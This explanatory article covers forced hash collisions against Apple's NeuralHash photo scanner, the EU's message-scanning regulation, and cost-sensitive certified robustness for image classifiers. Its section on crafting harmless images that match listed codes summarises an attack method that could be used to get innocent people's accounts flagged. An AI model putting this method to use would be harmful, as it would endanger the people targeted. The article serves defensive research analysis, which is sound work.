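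Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and described how it works. The network converts a photo into a vector z of 128 numbers. The system then multiplies z by 96 fixed vectors, b₁ to b₉₆, and keeps only the signs of the results:

bit i = 1 if bᵢ·z > 0, and 0 otherwise.

The 96 bits are the photo's code. Unlike the codes used in digital signatures, NeuralHash is a perceptual hash, which should give similar pictures the same code or a similar one. This lets the system recognise a listed image after someone resizes or crops it. A neural network computes the code from the pixels, so an attacker who has the network can compute a gradient with respect to the pixels.

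### The threshold of 30 matches

Apple (2021) reported in its *Security Threat Model Review* that it compared 100 million harmless photographs with the list and found three false matches. A separate test on about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults produced none. For its calculations, Apple assumed one false match per million photos. It called this a safety margin of two orders of magnitude, but the assumed rate is only about 33 times the measured one.

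The phone would upload each photo with an encrypted "safety voucher" containing the comparison result and a small copy of the picture. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary* describes the cryptography that would stop the company from reading any voucher until an account passed a threshold number of matches. Apple expected to start with a threshold of 30, and promised that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion.

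At one false match per million photos, a library of 10,000 harmless photos has an expected 0.01 matches. If the matches are independent, the probability of at least 30 is about

0.01³⁰ ÷ 30! ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹³.

For a library of this size, a threshold of five would meet the one-in-a-trillion target. A threshold of 30 meets it for libraries of up to about six million photos, which fits Apple's statement that it assumed every library was larger than the largest real one.

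The independence assumption is the weakest part of this calculation. The privacy group Open Privacy objected that outsiders knew almost nothing about Apple's test photos, and that NeuralHash may not treat all images uniformly. Apple's figures support the second point. If photos were spread evenly over all possible 96-bit codes, the chance of matching a list of a million codes would be about 1 in 10²³, far below the rate of three in 100 million that Apple measured. Some codes must therefore be much more common than others, and a person who takes many pictures of one kind could have a higher risk than average.

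Near-duplicates are an extreme case. Suppose a library of 10,000 photos consists of 333 bursts of 30 almost identical frames, and all the frames in a burst have the same code. If the system counted each frame separately, a false match on one burst would be enough to flag the account, and the chance of that would be about 1 in 3,000.

### Harmless pictures with matching codes

In 2021, several programmers published software that could produce pairs of harmless pictures with the same NeuralHash code. Struppek's team then measured how often such an attack works. They used the codes of 20,580 dog photographs in place of the real list. For each of 10,000 other photographs from ImageNet, they found the closest code on this substitute list. They then used the gradient to adjust the photograph's pixels until all 96 bits of its code matched, with a penalty for visible changes.

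The attack succeeded for 90.81 percent of the photographs. In one example, a picture of a protest march received the same code as an unrelated image. Most of the altered pictures contained patches of colour, which Struppek and colleagues describe as sometimes conspicuous but often hardly noticeable. Their figures imply a typical change of about 4 steps out of 255 per pixel value, although the largest change in each picture averaged about 40.

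The long stand-in list probably made the attack easier. Two random 96-bit codes differ in 48 bits on average, but the closest of 20,580 random codes to a given image's code would usually differ from it in fewer than 30. An attacker who knew only a few of the codes on the real list would have to change more bits, which might lower the success rate or make the changes to the image more visible.

The team also found that attackers can make NeuralHash miss images it should match.

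### Why the one-in-a-trillion figure does not cover attacks

Apple's calculation covers only accidental matches. If an attacker places 30 crafted photos in somebody's library, and their codes are all on the list, the account reaches the threshold however rare chance matches are. Doubling the threshold to 60 would make an accidental flag even less likely, but the attacker would need only 30 more photos. At one in a trillion per account, the expected number of accidental flags among a billion accounts is 0.001, so a single successful attack would cause a thousand times as many false flags as chance.

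Apple's system would have checked only pictures being uploaded to iCloud Photos, so an attacker who sent someone 30 pictures would achieve nothing unless the phone or its owner added them to the library. Struppek and colleagues suggest that a government could alter political pictures and spread them on social media, so that supporters of a cause download them and the system flags their accounts.

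Apple did plan for deliberate false matches. Before it reported an account, a second code and a human reviewer would both have to confirm the finding. The probability that it reports an innocent user is therefore

P(account passes the threshold) × P(second code confirms, given that) × P(reviewer confirms, given both).

The first factor alone is tiny for accidental matches, but it is close to 1 in a successful attack, so protection has to come from the other two. Apple published no error rate for either. Struppek's team tested only whether they could force a match. Their experiment supports the claim that an attacker could get harmless pictures flagged, but it doesn't show that an innocent person would be reported to the police.

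### What each safeguard covers

The first obstacle is that the list is secret. Phones would have held it only in encrypted form, so an attacker couldn't read a code from it and alter a photo to match. This is more of an obstacle for pranksters than for governments, which may have access to the list, or for criminals who already possess abuse images and can compute the codes themselves. These criminals still would not know which of their images were listed. If half the images were, they would need about 60 crafted photos to get 30 matches.

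Apple would also have included only codes supplied by at least two child safety organisations under different governments. This would have protected against another kind of forced match, in which somebody adds a harmless picture's code to the list instead of altering a photo. One organisation's mistake, or pressure from one government, would not have been enough to get a code onto the list.

Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers would compute a second, independent perceptual hash from the small copies of the matching photos. Apple had not mentioned this step in its original announcement, according to the blog Educated Guesswork. Struppek and colleagues recommend a second hash on the server as a remedy, although Apple's August document already included one.

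If the two hashes respond to different features, altering a photo to match one shouldn't make it more likely to match the other. If the second hash also has a chance error rate of one in a million, the probability that at least one of 30 crafted photos matches on it is about 1 in 33,000. But attacks sometimes transfer between networks. In the guard model tests by Shi and colleagues, pictures made to trigger one guard also triggered another up to 3.7 percent of the time. At that rate, and with independent errors, there is a 68 percent chance that at least one of 30 photos passes the second check, but practically no chance that all of them do. Apple did not specify how many would have to pass.

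The attacker also can't compute a gradient for the second hash, because it exists only on Apple's servers. Educated Guesswork points out that if this hash leaked, Apple could replace it without updating anyone's phone. NeuralHash had no such protection, because every phone using the system would have carried a copy.

Human review should catch the most obvious forced matches. A reviewer who sees 30 pictures of dogs or protest marches will not report them as child abuse, and Apple said its reviewers would refer such a case to its engineers. Review is less reliable if a legal picture could pass for an illegal one in a low-resolution copy, as some adult pornography might. Reviewers also need time to look properly, so attackers could attempt a denial of service by overwhelming them with forced matches on many accounts, although the second hash should remove most of these pictures before a person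 sees them.

None of these safeguards would protect someone whose enemy planted real abuse images in their photo library. Both hashes would match and the reviewer would correctly identify the images, but the library's owner would be wrongly blamed for putting them there.

Together, the safeguards make it unlikely that crafted photos alone would have led Apple to report an innocent person. However, Apple's trillion-to-one figure is not evidence for this. The protection depends on the second hash staying secret and on reviewers being careful, and outsiders could not test either condition.

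### Apple's withdrawal

Apple never launched the system. It had postponed the plan by 4 September 2021 and scrapped it by September 2023, according to *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection*. In an August 2023 letter to the campaign group Heat Initiative, Apple argued that scanning privately stored photos would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to bulk surveillance, objections that would apply even if nobody could fool the scanner.

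### Message scanning in the European Union

The European Union has been debating similar technology for messages. In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to scan for child abuse images and signs that an adult was grooming a child. The orders could cover services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient can read a message. Mondaq's *Chat Control* reports that in October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the Council of member states, proposed dropping these orders, partly because of concerns about the technology's reliability.

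A separate, temporary exemption from EU privacy rules had allowed services to scan messages voluntarily since 2021. It expired on 3 April 2026 after the European Parliament refused to extend it. The Council then sent the measure back to Parliament. On 9 July, members voted 314 to 276 to reject the Council's position, but rejection required an absolute majority of 360, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs amend surveillance rules, online abuse detection faces stalled progress* (2026). Parliament amended the text to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. The Council accepted the change on 23 July, and the resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 allows voluntary scanning until 3 April 2028.

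According to Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*, the amendment rules out client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks a message before encrypting it. This also makes forced matches harder, because a company that scans only on its servers doesn't have to give attackers a copy of the network. Struppek and colleagues argue that attackers will always be able to compute or approximate gradients if the network is on their own device.

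The Norwegian page *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (Europalov, 2026) reproduces the regulation's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose. Under Recital 22, scanning technology should limit "the numbers and ratios of errors (false positives) to the maximum extent possible", but the recital doesn't set a maximum rate. Under Recital 21, there should be a complaints procedure for people whose harmless content a company has removed or reported.

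Under recital 25, companies should publish their false positive numbers and ratios within six months of the regulation's entry into force and then every January. The recital doesn't specify whether a ratio means the share of all scanned images or the share of flagged ones. These can differ enormously when abuse images are rare. It also doesn't list missed images among the figures to report. An error rate from ordinary traffic, like Apple's three in 100 million, would be weak evidence of how the system performs against an attacker.

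Human review is also less complete than in Apple's plan. Bluewin reports that companies may forward a suspected case only after a person has verified it. Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* (2026) calls this claim too broad, because the rules expressly require human confirmation only for previously unidentified material and possible grooming. A forced match imitates a known image, so the rules do not expressly require a person to confirm it. Companies must still ensure human oversight of their systems and may choose to check every match.

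Negotiations on the permanent law continued through the autumn. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) describes a dispute over whether services may voluntarily scan all users or must scan only suspects. *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reports that a sixth round of political talks at the end of September brought no agreement on private chats. By 26 November, Ireland, now chairing the Council, hoped to finish on 8 December. Parliament's negotiators still insisted that services search only for known material, in the messages of specific users and with a judge's approval, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026).

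Restricting scans to known material would prevent false alarms from classifiers that try to recognise new abuse images, but forced matches would still be possible. Requiring a judge's approval would do more against forced matches, because if services scanned only the messages of people already under suspicion, an attacker couldn't use a crafted picture to bring suspicion on anyone else.

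## Training and certifying classifiers when one error costs more

A miss is usually the worse error for a stop-sign detector, while a false alarm may be worse for a photo scanner. The usual training to resist small image changes treats all errors as equally bad. Some researchers have instead weighted errors by their harm during training, or looked for certificates against the more harmful error. A certificate proves that no change up to a certain size can cause a given mistake on a particular image.

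### A price for each mistake

*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) lists the harm of each mistake in a cost matrix. The entry C(j, k) is the cost when an attacker makes the classifier report class k for an image of class j, and an entry of zero means the mistake is treated as harmless. A two-class problem has two costs to set, one for a miss and one for a false alarm, while a ten-class problem has 90.

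Their certificates come from an earlier method by Wong and Kolter. For each image, the method computes a lower limit on the margin, which is the true class's score minus the score of a costly wrong class. The limit covers every version of the image within the perturbation budget. The exact minimum is too hard to find because a network contains many units that turn negative inputs into zero and pass positive ones on unchanged. The method therefore replaces each unit's graph, a bent line, with a triangle that contains it. For example, if a unit's input can be anything from −1 to 3, an input of 0 gives an output of 0 in the real network, but the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.75. Because the triangles include everything the real network can do, the true margin is never below the computed limit. A limit above zero proves that no attack within the budget can cause the mistake, but a limit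 below zero is inconclusive because the attack may exist only in the enlarged version of the network.

Zhang and Evans define two measures from these limits:

cost-sensitive robust error = (images with a costly mistake that the method can't rule out) ÷ (images of classes with at least one costly mistake)

robust cost = (total cost of all the mistakes that the method can't rule out) ÷ (images of classes with at least one costly mistake)

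For a two-class stop-sign detector where only misses have a cost, the robust error is an upper limit on the share of stop signs the detector misses under attack. If a miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, and the method can't protect 20 of 100 stop signs and 90 of 900 other pictures, the robust cost is (20 × 10 + 90 × 1) ÷ 1,000 = 0.29. With more classes, the robust cost can exceed the worst harm an attacker could do, because it adds up the costs of all the possible mistakes on each image. For example, an image where an attacker could cause a mistake costing 1 or a mistake costing 10 adds 11 to the sum, although one attack can cause only one of them.

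The training minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty. For an image of class j, the penalty is

log(1 + sum over costly classes k of C(j, k) × exp(−m)),

where m is the lower limit on the margin for class k. Mistakes with a cost of zero add nothing. Multiplying a cost by 10 has the same effect as demanding a margin that is higher by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3.

The penalty averages over each class separately, while the robust cost counts every image equally, so the two weight errors differently when positives are rare. If 1 percent of images are positive, training gives misses about 99 times as much weight, relative to false alarms, as the robust cost does with the same matrix. The experiments couldn't show this because their classes were about equally common.

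### Results on digits and small photographs

Zhang and Evans compared their method with uniform robust training, which treats all mistakes alike. The budget was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 for MNIST digits and 2 steps out of 255 for CIFAR-10 photographs. The table shows the cost-sensitive robust error for some of their tests.

| Costly mistakes | Uniform training | Cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|
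| A 4 read as a 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| An 8 read as any other digit | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| Any other digit read as an 8 | 5.24% | 0.54% |
| An even digit read as any other digit | 13.13% | 9.44% |
| A frog read as a bird | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| A dog read as anything else | 57.20% | 28.90% |
| Anything else read as a deer | 16.99% | 3.77% |

If 8 is the positive class, the second row covers false negative attacks and the third covers false positive attacks. The training helped against both, but Zhang and Evans trained a separate network for each row, so no single network achieved both gains.

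The gains were largest when few mistakes mattered. On MNIST, the robust error fell by 66 to 90 percent when only one of the 90 possible mistakes mattered, but by only 28 to 31 percent when half of them did. Zhang and Evans explain that uniform training uses much of a network's capacity to prevent unimportant mistakes. A two-class problem has only two possible mistakes, so the designer can save capacity only by giving up some protection against one of them.

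Cost-sensitive training hardly reduced accuracy on unaltered images. The uniformly trained network misclassified 3.39 percent of unaltered digits, and the cost-sensitive ones between 2.49 and 3.52 percent. On CIFAR-10, the error fell from 31.80 percent to between 24.80 and 31.55 percent. Part of this improvement may come from the different training objectives, because the uniform training used only worst-case margins while the cost-sensitive training also included the ordinary loss. The main drawback should be less robustness to mistakes assigned zero cost, but the paper's tables don't report the robust error for those.

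Zhang and Evans also tried unequal costs, based loosely on a forger who alters the numbers on a cheque. They set the cost of reading a smaller digit as a larger one to the square of the difference, so reading a 1 as a 9 had a cost of 64. The robust cost fell from 2.245 to 0.947.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The networks were small, and Zhang and Evans themselves call the datasets toys.

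### A vote among noisy copies

*Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) extended the idea to larger networks. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the network classify each one, and returns the most common label. A small change to the image can't shift the label counts very far, because the noisy copies of the altered image look much like those of the original.

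Suppose the correct class wins a share p of the votes and its strongest rival gets a share q. The answer then stays the same for any change smaller than

r = (σ ÷ 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)].

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 95 percent becomes 1.645. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The program estimates the vote shares from a limited number of copies, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

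Xin and colleagues calculate the certified radius using the strongest rival class that would be a serious error, instead of the strongest rival overall. Suppose a model that classifies skin images uses noise of strength 0.5, and the votes are 70 percent for melanoma, 25 percent for another cancer and 5 percent for a harmless mole. The ordinary radius is 0.30. If only the answer "mole" is a serious error, the radius rises to 0.54. A change to the image smaller than 0.54 might still switch the answer from melanoma to the other cancer, but the patient would see a doctor either way.

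With only two classes, positive and negative, each image has one possible wrong label, so the new radius is the same as the old one and any benefit has to come from training. Xin and colleagues penalise the network when it classifies an image correctly but with too small a radius, and the penalty grows with the cost of misclassifying that image.

The next table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images from a class where errors are more serious that each method certified at a radius of 0.5. A change of that size is small. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, it shifts each value by about 2.3 steps out of 255.

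| Costly mistakes | Best uniform method | Best reweighted older method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class read as any other | 27.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| One class read as one of several others | 45.2% | 75.3% | 80.4% |
| One class read as one other | 58.0% | 80.4% | 92.4% |

The reweighted methods are older training methods that give more weight to images from the costly class. They account for most of the gain, and nearly all of it in the first row. Ordinary accuracy was about 67 percent with the new method, slightly higher than with uniform training.

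Xin and colleagues also compared their method directly with the 2018 one, at a radius of 0.25 and with a single type of error treated as more serious. The new method certified 93.5 percent of the images, compared with 92.4 percent for the old one, and its ordinary accuracy was 80.9 percent, compared with 61.2 percent. The progress since 2018 has therefore been more in ordinary accuracy than in certification. The new method also works on larger photographs, which the old one can't handle.

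### Skin cancer at ten to one

The medical experiment in the same paper is the most relevant to false positives and false negatives. It used HAM10k, a set of pigmented skin lesion images, with two classes, malignant and benign. It counted a missed cancer as ten times as bad as a false alarm.

| Training | Accuracy | Cancers found without an attack | Cancers certified at a radius of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
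| Best uniform method | 82.7% | 25.0% | 21.1% |
| Best reweighted older method | 81.8% | 23.5% | 21.7% |
| New method | 83.2% | 41.3% | 34.4% |

The new method is clearly the best of the three, but it misses 58.7 percent of the cancers even without an attack. You can't see this from the accuracy figures alone. The paper's accuracy, precision and recall together imply that about 17 percent of the images were malignant, so a program that always answered "benign" would also be about 83 percent accurate.

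One reason for the misses may be that the costs affect the training but not the vote. The classifier reports a cancer only if more than half of the noisy copies look malignant, which is a strict rule when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose it instead reported a cancer whenever the malignant share p exceeded a lower threshold t. The radius for a reported cancer would then be

σ × [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(t)].

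This formula follows from the paper's mathematics, though it doesn't appear in the paper. With noise of strength 0.5, lowering t from 50 to 10 percent adds 0.64 to the radius of every cancer the classifier already detects and subtracts 0.64 from the radius of every benign image it still classifies as benign.

### Certifying only the positives

In *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) go further and certify only the positive class. They argue that in many applications the attacker wants only false negatives.

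The classifier first applies a simple feature map φ to the image x, then computes a score g(φ(x)) and reports a positive if the score is above zero. The feature map has a Lipschitz constant L, so a change to the image changes the features by at most L times as much. The function g is convex, so its graph curves upwards like a bowl and never falls below any of its tangents.

An attacker adds a change δ to an image with a positive score. Because g lies above its tangent,

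g(φ(x + δ)) ≥ g(φ(x)) + ∇g · (φ(x + δ) − φ(x)),

where ∇g is the gradient at the original image's features. The last term is lowest when the features move directly against the gradient. The dual norm of the gradient, written ‖∇g‖\*, is the most that a feature change of size 1 can lower the tangent. The features move by at most L‖δ‖, so

g(φ(x + δ)) ≥ g(φ(x)) − L × ‖∇g‖\* × ‖δ‖.

The right-hand side stays above zero, and the image stays positive, as long as

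‖δ‖ < g(φ(x)) ÷ (L × ‖∇g‖\*).

If the score is 2, the gradient norm is 4 and the constant is 1, the radius is 2 ÷ (1 × 4) = 0.5. If the attacker's limit applies to each pixel separately, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This sum also determines how far the linear attack can move a score.

Suppose an image has a single pixel x and the score is g(x) = x² − 2, with no feature map. At x = 2 the score is 2 and the slope is 4, so the certificate guarantees that the score stays positive for any change smaller than 0.5. The tangent reaches zero at x = 1.5 and the score itself at about 1.414, so the certified radius of 0.5 is valid but slightly smaller than the true one, about 0.586.

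The same argument fails for negatives, because a tangent to a convex function gives a lower bound on the score and certifying a negative requires an upper bound. At x = 1, the score is −1 and the slope is 2. The formula again gives a safe distance of 0.5, but the score becomes positive at x = 1.414, only 0.414 away. Designers can certify negatives by reversing the sign of the score before training, but they then lose the certificate for positives.

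They can also move the threshold. Lowering it by 1 has the same effect as adding 1 to every score, so the radius in the first example rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but it also causes more false alarms.

### What the convex shape costs

Convexity limits what the network can learn. Without a feature map, a network that classifies two images as negative must also classify any blend of them as negative. It can therefore learn a ring of positives around the negatives, but not the reverse. Pfrommer and colleagues solve the reverse case by adding the absolute value of each input to the features.

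The network g has no negative weights between its hidden layers, which keeps it convex. A convex network could in principle separate all the cats from the dogs in CIFAR-10's training pictures, but the one trained without a feature map classified only 73.4 percent of them correctly.

The team tested the method on handwritten 3s and 8s, shirts and T-shirts, cats and dogs, and malware. When attacks were measured by the sum of all the pixel changes, its certified radii matched or beat those of every other method tested. For other measures of size, its radii were comparable with those of specialised methods but not the largest. Computing a certificate took 2 or 3 milliseconds, compared with 2 seconds to nearly 2 minutes for randomized smoothing. To compare the methods fairly, the team set each threshold so that both classes had the same accuracy. The results therefore don't show how the certificates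 perform at a threshold chosen because one error matters more than the other.

For the malware test, each byte of a program became one grey pixel in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. A radius of r means that an attacker who rewrites any r bytes will still be detected. The radii were about a hundred times as large as those from smoothing. But the main test separated one family of malware from 24 others, because licences generally prevent researchers from sharing harmless commercial programs. A "miss" therefore meant mistaking one kind of malware for another. Pfrommer and colleagues call the result primarily illustrative, since a programmer can change a great many bytes by reordering unrelated instructions, without changing what the program does.

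### Attacks that aim at cost

A defender can also leave the network unchanged and report the class with the lowest expected cost instead of the most likely class. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack, 2019) tested whether an attacker could also exploit the costs.

The researchers used an existing network for the 1,000 ImageNet classes that was already trained to resist attacks. They picked 100 classes at random as sensitive and set a cost of 200 for mistaking a sensitive class for an ordinary one, 5 for the reverse, and 1 or 2 for other mistakes. Their new attack raises the expected cost of the classifier's lowest-cost answer rather than steering the image towards a particular wrong class. This leaves the network uncertain between classes that have a high cost when confused.

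| Attack | Accuracy, most likely class | Average cost | Accuracy, lowest expected cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 6.47 | 61.2% | 2.38 |
| Random wrong class | 57.0% | 8.44 | 41.4% | 2.94 |
| Costly wrong class | 56.9% | 8.45 | 41.0% | 2.98 |
| New attack on cost | 60.1% | 13.94 | 49.2% | 3.50 |

The new attack did the most harm to the ordinary classifier, more than doubling its average cost, but it lowered accuracy the least. Comparing the attacks by accuracy alone would therefore have ranked it as the weakest.

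Under the new attack, the classifier that minimised expected cost still did less harm (3.50) than the ordinary classifier did without any attack (6.47), but its accuracy on unaltered images was about 7 percentage points lower.

The attacks used only ten steps. When Hartnett and colleagues allowed up to 1,000, the new attack did less well relative to the others against the cost-minimising classifier, though it remained far more effective against the ordinary one. The new attack also suits two-class problems poorly. The expected cost of the lowest-cost answer peaks at the threshold in these problems, so the attack would pull an image to the threshold instead of pushing it clearly across. An attacker who wants a miss or a false alarm would probably do better to target that error directly.

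### Wrong costs and the wrong attacker

All these methods need someone to specify how bad each error is. Hartnett and colleagues note that it is hard to say whether a missed tumour is 10, 100 or 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, and they leave the effect of inaccurate estimates to future work.

Whether cost-sensitive training is better than uniform training can depend on which errors attackers try to cause. Suppose uniform training leaves 20 percent of positives and 10 percent of negatives open to attack, while cost-sensitive training leaves 5 percent of positives and 40 percent of negatives open. Among 10,000 images with 100 positives, the cost-sensitive network protects 15 more positives but exposes 2,970 more negatives. It is better regardless of how harmful false alarms are if attackers only try to cause misses, but if they attack every image, it is better only when a miss is more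 than 198 times as harmful as a false alarm.

The assumption about what the attacker wants can therefore matter more than the exact error costs. Pfrommer and colleagues write that a spammer will try to make the filter accept a spam email, "never conversely", and they list hate speech removal and network traffic filtering as similar cases. This is true of spammers, but researchers have also studied attackers who want false alarms, which led to the dictionary attack on spam filters and the altered holiday photographs that guard models block. A certificate for the positives doesn't protect against such attackers.

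A defender who doesn't know which error the attacker wants can refuse to classify suspicious images. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes a detector that provably refuses every adversarial image within its budget, but also refuses some unaltered ones. An earlier certified detector is guaranteed to flag only adversarial images, but it misses some. The 2026 paper recommends choosing between the two according to which error is worse, so the defender still has to compare the errors. Refusal also doesn't help against an attacker who wants to deny people a service, because refusing a legitimate photograph denies its owner the service just as blocking it would.

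The guarantees also hold only if the attacker stays within the budget. *Position* (2025) claims in its title that certified robustness does not yet imply model security. A certificate for changes of two or three steps per pixel doesn't cover a printed patch on a stop sign or a scan from which a generator has erased a tumour, whichever error the designers chose to guard against.
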